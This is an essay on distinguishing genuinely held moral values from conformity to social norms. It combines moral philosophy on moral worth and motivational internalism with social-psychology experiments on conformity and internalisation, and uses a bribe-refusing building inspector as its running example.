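# How to tell held moral values from conformity to social norms

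## The question and the terms it needs

People often do what is morally right when everyone around them is doing the same. Some do so because what is at stake matters to them. Others go along with what their group expects, and would act differently if the group expected something else. Philosophers have treated this difference as a question about motive, and psychologists have treated it as a question about social influence. Both find it hard to study because an onlooker sees only the act, which can have several quite different causes.

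The standard illustration is Kant's shopkeeper, from *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges everyone the same price, so that a child pays no more than anyone else. His customers get honest service, but where trade is brisk, a prudent merchant charges a fixed price anyway because it is good for business. Kant argues that the fair price is therefore not enough to show that the man acts from duty or from principles of honesty.

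Kant then concludes that this merchant acted purely out of self-interest. An onlooker could not conclude this from the fact that honesty was profitable, because a rival who cared about honesty for its own sake would charge the same prices and make the same profit. Kant can settle the motive because he made the merchant up. We have to infer the motives of real people, and a real merchant's prices would not show which of these motives he had.

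Kant's merchant is honest because honesty is good for business. Many other right acts conform to a social norm, which is a rule that members of a group follow largely because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. For example, a building inspector may refuse the money that contractors sometimes offer her to pass an unsafe staircase. Her colleagues refuse such bribes too, and they would be appalled at anyone who didn't. Her refusal has at least four possible explanations.

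Perhaps the inspector holds the value behind the act. A held value is a commitment to something a person sees as important in itself, and it guides her conduct whether or not others expect it. An inspector who holds this value cares that nobody falls down the stairs and that a permit doesn't go to whoever pays for it.

Perhaps her parents or her first supervisor drilled into her that she shouldn't take money, and she now follows that rule without supervision. Psychologists call this process internalisation. But if someone asks her what the rule is for, she can say little except that it is the rule.

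Perhaps she fears disapproval. She would like the money, and what stops her is the thought of her colleagues' faces if they found out.

She may instead take her colleagues' conduct as evidence of what is right. She is new, a contractor has sent her a hamper at Christmas, and she does not know whether it is a bribe. She notices that the experienced inspectors send theirs back, concludes that this must be the right thing to do, and does the same.

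A person can hold a moral value and conform to a social norm at the same time. An inspector may care about the staircase and also dread her colleagues' contempt. The question is then whether caring would be enough to make her act the same way without the dread.

### Two kinds of social influence

The inspector who fears disapproval and the one who learns from her colleagues both conform, in the sense that they act or judge as others do because the others do so or expect it. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these two kinds of influence their usual names. Normative social influence is influence to meet the expectations of others, where meeting them brings good feeling and failing to meet them brings alienation. Informational social influence is influence to accept information from others as evidence about reality.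 The two commonly occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can say things she disbelieves in order to agree with the people around her, and she can accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard adapted a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A student has to say which of three lines matches a given line. The answer is easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants, who are working for the experimenter, all give the same wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard ran two such series with 101 students across several conditions, and counted how many of each student's errors, out of a possible 24, matched the group's. Students who sat face to face with the others averaged 7.08 such errors, and those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button averaged 5.92. When Deutsch and Gerard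 also told students behind partitions that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average was 12.47.

Hiding the students from one another removed only a small part of the effect. With the lines in plain view, the hidden students still made an average of 2.77 errors in 12 chances, while people Asch had tested alone made well under one. Deutsch and Gerard argue that the students treated the others' answers as information, as someone might defer to a measuring instrument that had never been wrong. That is plausible, but many of the students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so some probably still worried about what the others would think.

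The theatre-ticket result is more surprising, because conformity doubled even though nobody could see anybody. Seven of the 15 students in that condition wrote afterwards of an obligation to the other members, and none in the comparison condition did. So a sense of obligation to the group is enough to produce normative influence, even without an audience. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because a prize for accuracy might also have made students think harder about whether three other people could all be wrong, which would be informational influence. According to a later textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, experiments on Asch's model show some decline in conformity in North America since the 1950s, but a considerable amount wherever researchers have run them.

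Psychologists also distinguish two results of influence. Public compliance is going along outwardly without accepting the judgement behind the act. Private acceptance is coming to believe that what the others say or do is right. These results correspond only loosely to the two kinds of influence. The BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* says that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, while *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that it may. Normative influence can also lead to private acceptance. For example, someone who begins by sending back hampers for fear of gossip can end up convinced that hampers are wrong.

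Private acceptance is a change of belief. It is not yet a held value, because a person can believe that taking bribes is wrong without minding it very much.

Deutsch and Gerard's distinction also doesn't match the one between holding a value and conforming. They allow that the expectations behind normative influence may be a person's own, so that she thinks well of herself when she meets them and feels anxious or guilty when she doesn't. On that definition, the inspector with the absorbed rule is under normative influence even when she is alone in the building. The inspector who holds the value may be too, if she would feel guilty about the staircase. A group can also expect its members to be independent, so someone who resists the majority may still be doing what is expected. When Deutsch and Gerard had students first write down their own answer on a signed sheet that the experimenter would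 collect, errors in the face-to-face condition fell from 7.08 to 2.52. They attributed this to a social expectation that people stick to their own judgement.

Informational influence raises a different problem, because someone who copies others may still care about doing what is right. The new inspector with the hamper copies her colleagues, and would have kept it if they had kept theirs. But she isn't only conforming, since she wants to do the right thing and lacks a fact about what that is. Cunningham, in *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, reports the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's proposal that an agent deserves moral credit for a right act only if she acts both from concern for doing what is right and from knowledge that the act is right. Colleagues can supply the knowledge, but the inspector must already have the concern, or the knowledge would not move her to act. Most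 people learned most of what they know about right and wrong from somebody else, and it would be absurd to conclude that none of them care about it.

Still, she might take the returned hampers as evidence that keeping one is wrong, or only that it is risky, since her colleagues know the auditors and she doesn't. Both inferences are informational influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, but only the first engages any concern for what is right. Their comparison with the measuring instrument suggests a check using a source whose approval she couldn't seek, such as a written guide to gifts that gives reasons. If the guide would have moved her as much as the sight of the returned hampers, then she wasn't moved by her colleagues' good opinion. Whether she turns to its pages on ethics or its pages on audits will indicate whether she was concerned with wrongdoing or with risk.

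### How much a sign can show

When someone refuses a bribe, an observer can't see directly whether she holds a moral value or merely conforms to a norm. The observer has to infer her motive from signs, such as what she lost by refusing, whether she found it hard, and what she does when she is alone with the money. The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how probable it would be if she held the value and how probable it would be if she merely conformed. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. By Bayes's rule, the odds that she holds the value after the sign appears equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

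Suppose an observer initially assigns a 50% probability each to a held value and mere conformity. We can then compare two signs using invented percentages.

| Holders who show the sign | Conformers who show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a held value if she shows it | Probability if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 31% |

Almost everyone who holds the value shows the sign in the top row, but so do almost all the conformers, so seeing it is almost no evidence that someone holds the value. Four in ten holders lack the sign in the bottom row, yet seeing it raises the probability that the inspector holds the value from 50% to 86%, because conformers seldom show it. People easily miss this because they naturally look for signs of good character by asking what all good people do. Signs found that way are useful mostly when they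 are absent. If the inspector lacks the top-row sign, the probability falls from 50% to 33%.

The refusal itself is weak evidence by this standard. In an honest office almost everyone refuses, whatever their reasons, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her refusal barely changes the odds. The same refusal would be strong evidence of a held value in an office where most people take the money, because few conformers would refuse there.

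Interpreting any sign requires knowing how common the value is among inspectors. If only one inspector in ten holds the value, even a sign that is six times as likely among those who hold it as among those who don't raises the probability to just 40%.

The other is that people who merely conform do so for different reasons. Assume for now that half are inspectors who fear disapproval and half follow an absorbed rule without caring about its point. Suppose the sign is that she refuses when nobody could ever find out, and that 60% of holders do so but only 10% of the fearful. If all conformers were fearful, the bottom row of the table would apply, and the probability of a held value would be 86%. But people with an absorbed rule may well refuse too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions that players in one-off, anonymous games routinely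 cooperate, and that researchers who study norms as a product of evolution attribute this to norms the players have internalised. If 60% of the rule-followers also refuse, the sign can't distinguish them from holders, though it still separates holders from the fearful. Then 35% of conformers overall show the sign, and the probability of a held value falls from 86% to 63%.

### Why the cause matters

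If the staircase gets an honest inspection either way, why should anyone care about the inspector's reasons?

One reason to distinguish held values from conformity is that moral credit depends on a person's motives. In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh separates whether a person did the right thing from whether she can take credit for it. In Cunningham's opening example, somebody avoids shops that rely on sweatshop labour merely to fit in with ethically conscious friends. This person does the right thing but earns no moral credit for it. Philosophers call this credit moral worth, and an act has it when the agent did right from the right motive and not by luck.

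Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* (2002) that right action can be a matter of luck even when the motive behind it is dependable. She adapts Kant's shopkeeper into a grocer who charges fair prices for profit, and places him in a world where an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to right action. The grocer would always act rightly there, but his good conduct would still seem accidental, because his reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them fair. If she is right, the inspector would not deserve credit for a perfect record alone.

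Trust is a second, more disputed answer. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. After somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may still rely on the shop because they expect the owner to protect his profits by keeping the food safe. To trust him, they must rely on his good will towards them. He can disappoint customers who merely rely on him, but he can betray only those who trust him. On this view, tenants can rely on an inspector who fears her colleagues, but that reliance is not trust.

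Other philosophers think motive matters less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Margaret Urban Walker holds that a trustworthy person may be acting from fear of penalties, and Katherine Hawley holds that trustworthy people need only act in line with their commitments, "regardless of motive". Even if Hawley is right, and tenants can properly trust the fearful inspector so long as she does her job, they still need some ground for expecting her to keep doing it, so they have to know something about why she does it.

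The question of trust leads to prediction, where the practical stakes are highest. Kant thought that right conduct without a moral ground is "only contingent and precarious", since other motives will sometimes produce lawful acts but more often unlawful ones. The "more often" is doubtful, because in a well-run office fear of disapproval might produce only lawful acts for an entire career. Kant's stronger point is that someone who is truthful only out of prudence can find it very advantageous to stop being truthful. What the fearful inspector does depends on what her colleagues would think, and that can change.

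Suppose a new director takes a share of every bribe, and within a year most of the office is taking them. The inspector who refused bribes because she feared disapproval now has reason to fear it if she refuses. The inspector who absorbed a rule may hold out for some time, unless her rule was always to do as the office does. The inspector who learned from her colleagues has to decide whether they have discovered something about accepting hampers or have simply been bought, and if she cares about what is right, she will want to know which. The inspector who cares about the staircase still has the same reason to refuse, because the new director hasn't changed the staircase.

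## What it is to hold a moral value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* points out that a person can judge an antibiotic to be the best cure for an infection without being moved by that judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can judge bribery to be wrong in the same detached way. If nobody can, anyone who believes that bribes are wrong already has some motive to refuse them, and private acceptance is closer to a held value than it first seemed.

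### Judging and being moved

Motivational internalism is the view that a person who judges an action to be right necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (Strandberg, 2007) presents this as a claim about meaning. Externalists deny it. They hold that the judgement and the desire to act on it are separate states, so someone could make the judgement without having the desire.

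People who are unwell are a problem for this simple form of internalism. The survey *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* mentions apathy, depression and exhaustion as conditions in which someone might make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it. Many internalists therefore qualify their claim. In Michael Smith's version, a person who judges an action right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational, for instance because her will is weak.

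A harder case is Patrick, whom Sigrún Svavarsdóttir invented for *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). As Wallace (2001) describes him, Patrick is good at moral thinking and accepts moral conclusions, but shows no sign of caring whether he lives up to them. Internalists can reply that his motive is too faint to notice, or that he uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Svavarsdóttir answers that anyone explaining Patrick's behaviour should consider the obvious hypothesis that he believes the moral conclusions and doesn't care. She thinks internalists' only ground for excluding that hypothesis in advance is internalism itself, and Wallace agrees.

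If Patrick is possible, an inspector could sincerely believe that bribes are wrong and refuse every one, yet do so only because she fears her colleagues. If internalism is true, her belief also gives her at least some motivation to refuse, but that motivation might be too weak to make her turn down a large bribe. Either way, to know why she refuses bribes, we need to know what she wants as well as whether she sincerely condemns them.

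### Smith's argument and the charge of fetishism

When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, what they want to do usually changes too. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that only internalists can explain this satisfactorily. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, describes Smith's example of a man who has always voted for the libertarian party. A friend convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats, and he then wants to. For an internalist, the new motive comes with the new judgement, while an externalist has to find a separate desire to explain the change.

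The argument depends on an ambiguity in "wanting to do what is right". Somebody who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or she may want some sloop or other. Philosophers call the first a desire *de re* (about the thing) and the second a desire *de dicto* (about what fits the description). An inspector who wants to do what is right *de re* wants things that are right, or that she believes are right, such as keeping tenants from falling downstairs. She need not be thinking of them as right when she wants them. If she wants to do what is right *de dicto*, she wants to do whatever fits the description "right".

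Smith thinks neither desire helps the externalist. Before the conversation, the voter's *de re* desire was to vote libertarian, and externalism doesn't explain why a new belief would remove that desire. A *de dicto* desire would explain the switch, because he wanted to do the right thing all along and has only changed his view of what it is. But then, Smith argues, he cares about justice only because it happens to be right. A husband like this would want to save his drowning wife only because he had concluded that saving her was right. Good people care directly about honesty, justice, and their friends and children, and Smith calls caring only about doing right "a fetish or moral vice". He has since revised other parts of the book, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he says that much of its argument still stands.

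Strandberg defends the *de re* explanation. Many changes of moral judgement result from changes of factual belief. He imagines a woman who thinks it right not to give to beggars because they would spend the money on drugs. When she learns that they wouldn't, she starts giving. She wanted to help people in need all along, so her change can be explained without a desire to do "whatever is right". Even when someone changes her view of what makes actions right, the new view often connects with something she already cared about, though Strandberg concedes that it won't always.

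Lillehammer defends the *de dicto* desire to do what is right. In one of his cases, a wife who is tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She knows that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but for the moment she is indifferent to them, and only her standing desire to do what is right stops her. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and goes to the police because it is right, knowing that his son will be executed. It would be bizarre to think less of this man for lacking a direct desire to send his son to his death. Lillehammer also says that externalists may not owe Smith an explanation of why the motives of good and strong-willed people follow their moral judgements, since we only call people good and strong-willed if their motives do so.

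Svavarsdóttir accepts that people act on their moral judgements because they desire to be moral, but denies that this is a defect. According to Wallace, she holds that someone with this desire can also care directly about fairness or other people's welfare, and may come to do so over time even if the desire to be moral came first. Vanessa Carbonell, in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (2013), starts from the morally best people. On one prominent account, a desire to do right drives these people, and it would be puzzling if they turned out to be fetishists.

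These replies seem to me to defeat the general charge, but not the narrower one that something is wrong with a person who cares about doing right but about nothing that makes actions right. The wife in Lillehammer's example isn't like that, because her indifference is temporary. Neither is the father, who presumably minds about murder.

Smith's starting point also suggests observing what people do after they change their minds about what is right. Suppose the inspector has always let contractors buy her lunch, as everyone in the office does, and an article on how small gifts affect judgement persuades her that this is wrong. If she starts paying for herself while her colleagues keep accepting free lunches, their example can't be what changed her. The speed of the change may also indicate what she wants. If she wants to do whatever is right, she should want to pay as soon as she is persuaded.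 If she has only particular concerns, and the article appeals to none of them, she may agree with it and still want the free lunch.

### A conformer at one remove

Lillehammer writes that the wife's desire to do right is "playing the role of an internalised norm". This is a problem for treating such a desire as proof of a held value. The new inspector with the hamper wanted to do right and learned from her colleagues what that was. If her whole idea of what is right came from them, her desire to do right would lead her to act exactly as a desire to fit in would.

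Whether she is merely conforming depends on how she regards her colleagues' opinions. If she treats them as evidence of what is right, she can understand how everyone in the office might be mistaken, and she could be convinced that they are. But if "right" simply means to her what the people around her approve of, then wanting to do right is wanting to do what they approve of, and she is conforming indirectly.

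Arpaly makes a similar objection to the *de dicto* desire in general. In her view, a commitment to doing whatever is right deserves no praise if the agent would seriously consider "maximize the beauty of ducks" as a candidate for what is right. Jessica Isserow replies that this objection concerns agents who don't know what morality is. In *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* (2020), she credits a concern for rightness only to people with some understanding of what morality is about, such as what we owe to one another. She excludes people who obey rules with no idea why they apply, and people who fully understand the rules but care about them only as rules. Someone with the kind of conscience Isserow has in mind tries to find out whether the principles they live by are the ones they ought to live by.

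Arpaly argues that when we take moral advice, our choice of expert reflects values we already hold. If Donna defers to Enid because both of them care about equality, Donna's concern for equality earns her credit for following Enid's advice. Isserow thinks this leaves too little room for Donna to learn anything. Enid may point out something Donna had never considered, and a conscientious person will be ready to revise her values when that happens.

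The inspector's position is worse than Donna's, because the personnel department chose her colleagues for her. Arpaly's defence can therefore apply to her only if she is selective about which of them she listens to. If she gives weight to the colleague who climbs into roof spaces to check the joists, and none to the popular one everybody suspects of taking money, her selection shows a concern for something besides approval, which simply following the majority would not show.

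Wallace raises the same difficulty about entire communities. He complains that Svavarsdóttir's account makes the desire to be moral an optional extra, like a taste for clams, and doesn't show that morality deserves anyone's concern. This leaves open the possibility that morality is a "collective fetish". He thinks virtuous people see the rightness of an action as a reason to do it, and are not just attracted to right actions. This requirement is reasonable, but it is a weak test in practice because a well-trained conformer will also say that the rightness of an act is a reason to do it. Asking her what makes the act right is more revealing.

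### Acting for what makes an act right, or because it is right

Philosophers disagree about which of the two desires makes a person deserve credit for a right act. Arpaly holds, as does Julia Markovits in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), that a right act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right and cares about those reasons for their own sake. On this view, the inspector deserves credit if she refuses to pass the staircase because somebody could be killed on it, even if she doesn't also think that refusing is right. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn can likewise deserve credit for helping a runaway slave while believing that he is doing wrong.

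The view fits many ordinary judgements. When someone carries an elderly man's groceries to his car out of kindness, we praise her without first checking that she was thinking of her duty. Sometimes the thought of duty even seems to spoil the act. The philosopher Bernard Williams said that a husband who must first check that he is permitted to save his wife rather than a stranger has "one thought too many".

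Others hold that moral worth requires a concern for rightness itself, mostly because they worry about luck. Suppose the inspector fails the staircase because she feels sorry for the tenants. Next week the same sympathy might lead her to pass an unsafe one for a contractor who is close to bankruptcy. If her motive isn't sensitive to whether she is acting rightly, it seems accidental when she does. Sliwa requires both concern for rightness and moral knowledge, which would exclude such cases. In *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), Zoë Johnson King reaches a similar view by arguing that, in general, someone does a thing accidentally if she has no idea that she is doing a thing of that type. She concludes that moral worth requires doing the right thing deliberately.

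In *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, Isserow (2022) thinks that when the features that make an act right move someone to do it, her success is an achievement, even if she never thinks of the act as right. Isserow compares her to a young philosopher with imposter syndrome who writes groundbreaking papers while believing they are mediocre. The philosopher isn't trying to write excellent papers, but their excellence is no accident, because it comes from her ability. By contrast, a chess player who moves her knight to good squares only because she likes L-shapes is just lucky. Isserow thinks the person who acts rightly is like the philosopher because her motive fits what makes the act right.

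Isserow holds a pluralist view, on which an act can have moral worth if either its rightness or the considerations that make it right motivate the agent, and neither motive is worthier in itself. In her 2020 paper, she describes Schmuck Finn, who, like Huckleberry Finn, helps a slave to escape. Moral philosophy has convinced him that slavery is wrong, but he still feels contempt for the man he is helping, and he helps only because he wants to do right. She thinks he deserves praise because he questions feelings he was brought up to have and refuses to act on them.

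Opponents object that conscience can be badly wrong, and that nobody wants to praise a conscientious slaveholder. Isserow responds that concrete concerns can go wrong too. A father who can't bear to see his daughter frightened may take her home without her inoculation. Both sides therefore have to deal with misguided motives, but this doesn't make the slaveholder any easier to accept. Isserow doubts that real slaveholders were justified in thinking slavery permissible, and her pluralism is also compatible with a rule that only objectively right acts count.

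Pluralism seems the right view for separating held values from conformity. Neither fear of contempt nor a wish to belong is a concern for rightness or for what makes an act right. But the two creditable motives lead to different behavior. Suppose that on her way out the inspector notices a rotten balcony on the building next door, which isn't on her list and nobody expects her to look at. If she cares whether people fall, she has a reason to report it. If she cares about doing right, we should expect her to investigate when she is unsure, even where the answer might be inconvenient. An inspector who only wants to do what is expected can stop asking once she knows what the others do.

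### Duty as a backup motive

Some Kantians have tried to avoid the choice by treating duty as a background commitment. On their view, affection or sympathy can move a person to act, as long as the person has an underlying commitment to morality. Isserow's 2022 paper distinguishes several versions of this idea.

In one version, duty works as a filter. Beth helps her friend John move house because he needs help, but she is disposed to help only if she judges it right. If a nearby disaster required her medical skills, she would go there instead. Isserow attributes something close to this view to Philip Stratton-Lake and argues that it demands too much. Parents often make great sacrifices for their children without first considering whether doing so is permissible, and it seems harsh to give them no credit when the sacrifices are right.

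In Paul Benson's version, as she reads it, duty is more like a sleeping bodyguard. Beth helps John without thinking about whether it is permissible, and she considers duty only if something suggests that she is about to do wrong. In an example of Philip Pettit's, a request for help moving apartment raises no such concern, but a request for help moving a body does.

Isserow has two objections to this version. First, a motive that stayed inactive contributed nothing to the act. She compares this to the case of Don, a student who leaves his partner to do all the work on a joint project and then assures her that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Don can't claim part of the credit for that. Second, few people have such a dependable commitment. As Markovits says, "We all have our breaking points". Isserow imagines a thoroughly selfish man who for once is overcome with concern for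 a trapped child and runs into a collapsing building to save her. It would be strange to deny him credit just because he would normally have walked past.

I find both objections persuasive as claims about credit for a single act, but holding a value is a condition of a person over time. Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, finds two corresponding ideas in Kant. The worth of an action depends on the motive that produced it, whereas the worth of a person on an occasion depends on the principle she has adopted. A mother who feeds her child from love may also hold a principle that would lead her to do it if the love failed. Don's assurance is a poor claim to credit, but if his partner wanted to know whether he was committed to the project, she should ask what he would have done if she had fallen ill.

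So an inspector who refuses only out of fear may still hold the value, if her concern for the tenants would make her refuse without the fear. As long as fear is enough to make her refuse, another refusal can't distinguish her from a colleague who has only the fear. To find out whether her concern would be enough, someone has to observe her when fear no longer motivates her.

### Frankfurt on caring

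Harry Frankfurt started from desire rather than morality. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants that craving not to move him to act. He identifies with the second desire and regards the first almost as an outside force. An inspector tempted by a bribe can similarly side with her reluctance to take it. A fearful inspector might instead side with the temptation and wish she had the nerve.

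Frankfurt later distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. A person can stop wanting something without thinking herself worse off. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on caring, and tries to revive the concern if it weakens. She has also invested herself in it, so she feels harmed when it is harmed. On this account, we could learn something from how the inspector reacts to news that a staircase has collapsed in another city, where neither her record nor her reputation is at stake.

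Some caring also produces what Frankfurt called volitional necessity, in which a person cannot bring herself to act otherwise. His best-known illustration is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do nothing else. Another is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't do it, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the arguments.

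The inspector might need money for her son's operation, decide to take the bribe, and then find that she cannot sign the certificate. Her own values could be stopping her, but so could fear or a rule that her parents drilled into her. Frankfurt distinguishes these cases by her attitude to the incapacity. A person under volitional necessity doesn't want to be rid of what constrains her, whereas someone with a phobia usually does. If the inspector is ashamed of her timidity the next day and wishes she had signed, her own values probably didn't stop her. Relief is harder to interpret, because she may just be glad that she wasn't caught.

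Another limitation of Frankfurt's account is that people can care about anything. He allows that a man might care about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. An inspector might care just as wholeheartedly about belonging, and find it unthinkable to let her colleagues down. She would satisfy all of Frankfurt's conditions and still be a conformer. We can therefore use his account to judge how deep a commitment is, but we need the accounts of moral worth to determine what the person must be committed to. The most plausible combination is that the inspector holds the value if she cares, in Frankfurt's sense, either about doing right or about the things that make refusing right.

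| Account | What the inspector must be like | Observation that counts for it | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalism (Smith) | Her judgement that bribes are wrong itself gives her a motive to refuse | An argument changes her mind, and her conduct changes while her colleagues' does not | She calls bribes wrong but, though well and clear-headed, feels no reluctance to take one |
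| Externalism with a desire to be moral (Svavarsdóttir) | She judges that bribes are wrong and separately wants to do right | She also acts on her moral judgements in matters that her office ignores | Like Patrick, she agrees that bribes are wrong and does not care |
| Response to what makes the act right (Arpaly, Markovits) | She cares for its own sake that nobody falls | She reports the rotten balcony | She ignores any danger that the rules do not cover |
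| Concern for rightness (Sliwa, Johnson King) | She wants to do right and knows that refusing is right | She investigates whether the office's practice is right | She stops asking once she knows what the others do |
| Either motive (Isserow) | She has at least one of the two concerns above | Either of the two observations above | Signs that she lacks both concerns |
| Duty as a backup motive (Benson) | Her commitment would make her refuse if her usual motive failed | She refuses after the usual motive has gone | She accepts as soon as it has gone |
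| Caring (Frankfurt) | She has invested herself in the value and wants to go on caring about it | She decides to take the money, cannot, and would not want to be able to | She wishes that she could get rid of her scruples |

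## How social norms are taken in

An inspector who holds a value probably learned it from other people, as did a colleague who merely follows a rule. Both may have started with a parent who forbade something and watched to make sure they obeyed. We can see where they diverge by tracing how a norm that someone enforces comes to guide a person who is alone.

### Obeying before and after the adult leaves

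Toddlers already obey in different ways. For *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect* (1995), Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan watched 103 mothers with children between 26 and 41 months old. The mothers asked the children to put toys away and not to touch some especially attractive ones. Some children showed what Kochanska and Aksan call situational compliance, in which a child cooperates but needs her mother to keep prompting her. In what they call committed compliance, the child seems to adopt her mother's aim and goes from one toy to the next without reminders. Children who showed more committed compliance also tended to keep to the rules when their mothers were out of the room, while situational compliance was not linked to keeping the rules alone.

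How a child obeys is a convenient clue to whether she has taken in a rule, because an observer can see it while the adult is still there. But a child might tidy steadily and leave forbidden toys alone simply because she is placid. Committed compliance, meaning eager obedience without reminders, was also more common where mother and child enjoyed each other's company. An eager two-year-old, who probably couldn't say what tidying is for, may therefore care more about her mother than about tidiness.

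*Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (Jonathan Freedman, 1965) gives better evidence about causes. An experimenter showed each of a group of primary-school boys several toys, of which a battery-powered robot was by far the most exciting, and told him that it was wrong to play with the robot. He threatened some boys with his anger and with punishment, and told the others nothing more. Then he left the room for a few minutes, and nearly all the boys in both groups obeyed. About six weeks later, a different experimenter gave the boys a drawing test in a room with the same toys, and said they could play with any of them while she marked it. Roughly a third of the boys who had received only the mild warning played with the robot, compared with well over half of those who had been threatened.

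Freedman explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have too little justification for what they have done. A boy who resists the robot under a severe threat knows why he resisted, but a boy given only a mild warning lacks that reason and may conclude that he himself thinks playing with it is wrong. Freedman also ran groups in which the first experimenter stayed in the room, and in those groups the severity of the threat made little difference to what the boys did later. This fits his explanation, because a watching adult is reason enough to obey.

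The mildly warned boys may instead have persuaded themselves that they didn't want the robot. Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith found in 1963 that children like a forbidden toy less after a mild threat than after a severe one. A boy who decided the robot was boring would leave it alone even if he didn't believe playing with it was wrong. Even if he did believe that, the experimenter never told him why it was wrong, so he had no reason for the rule to care about, which makes Freedman's boys more like the inspector who absorbed the rule than the one who cares about the staircase.

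### Kelman's three processes

Pressure can also make people express more agreement while changing their beliefs less. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953), the psychologist Herbert Kelman reported an experiment in which seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. He pressed some of them to agree with the message and promised them an attractive reward for it, and he left the others much freer. The pressed pupils agreed more in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer pupils had changed their minds more.

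Looking back in his memoir, Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, explains why he grew dissatisfied with a simple division between public conformity and private acceptance. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" sincerely believe what they have come to say, yet their belief depends on continuing support from others and never fully joins the rest of their values. He therefore distinguished three processes:

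- In compliance, a person accepts influence to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval.
- In identification, she accepts it to keep up a satisfying relationship that is part of how she sees herself. (This is not Frankfurt's identification with a desire.)
- In internalisation, she accepts it because it fits her own value system.

An inspector might refuse gift hampers because the director controls promotions, because she wants to be like a senior colleague she admires, or because an engineer has explained how gifts lead to bad certificates and she doesn't want bad certificates issued.

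*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) tested whether these three processes have different observable effects. Black college freshmen each listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker had control over things the students needed, one was attractive to them, and one was credible (expert and trustworthy). The fourth, included for comparison, was low on all three. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker could monitor their answers to the first and was prominent in their minds. During the second, he was still prominent but could not monitor their answers. During the third, he could not monitor their answers and was not prominent.

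| Speaker's source of power | Monitoring and prominent | Prominent only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over rewards | Opinion change appears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Attractiveness | Appears | Appears | Disappears |
| Credibility | Appears | Appears | Appears |

The table gives the pattern that Kelman predicted and reports finding. His method separates motives well because it removes the possible supports for an opinion one at a time. The middle row is a problem for anyone who uses secrecy as a test. An inspector who refuses bribes because she wants to be like her mentor will also refuse when she is alone, provided she has him in mind. An observer could expose her dependence on him only by watching her when she wasn't thinking of him.

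Internalisation in Kelman's sense is also narrower than the process by which a rule comes to guide someone without enforcement, because it requires the person to already have a value system that the new opinion can fit. His credible speaker may have shown the students what their values implied, but the experiment does not establish how they acquired those values. Part of what he calls internalisation is therefore Deutsch and Gerard's informational influence on someone who already holds the relevant values.

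Another experiment, which Kelman ran in 1960, suggests that people hold an attitude differently when it fits their existing values. Participants heard a recorded message in favour of a new science education programme. For some, Kelman linked agreement with groups they admired and disagreement with groups they disliked. For others, he explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, a value important to them. The attitudes of those who heard about responsibility depended less on whether they had the speaker in mind, were more flexible and complex, and extended more readily to other issues.

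This flexibility would be worth looking for in the inspector. If she refuses gifts because they bias judgement, she can see why a cup of tea from a tenant is harmless and why a contractor's offer of a job for her nephew isn't, even if the office rules mention neither. But a well-run office may teach its exceptions along with its rules, so only her responses to cases nobody has taught her would be strong evidence that she holds the value herself.

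### Reasons on a scale

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, uses a scale to describe how fully a person has taken in a norm. Under external regulation, a person acts for rewards or to avoid punishment. Under introjected regulation, she has taken in the demand and enforces it on herself through guilt, shame or anxiety. Under identified regulation, she considers the behaviour important to her own goals, and under integrated regulation, she has also made that goal consistent with her other values.

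The scale is based on a distinction between what is inside a person and what she experiences as coming from herself. Guilt is inside the inspector, but it can feel like something pushing her. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) therefore call an action controlled, and its regulation compliance, even when the force compelling it is "intrapsychic".

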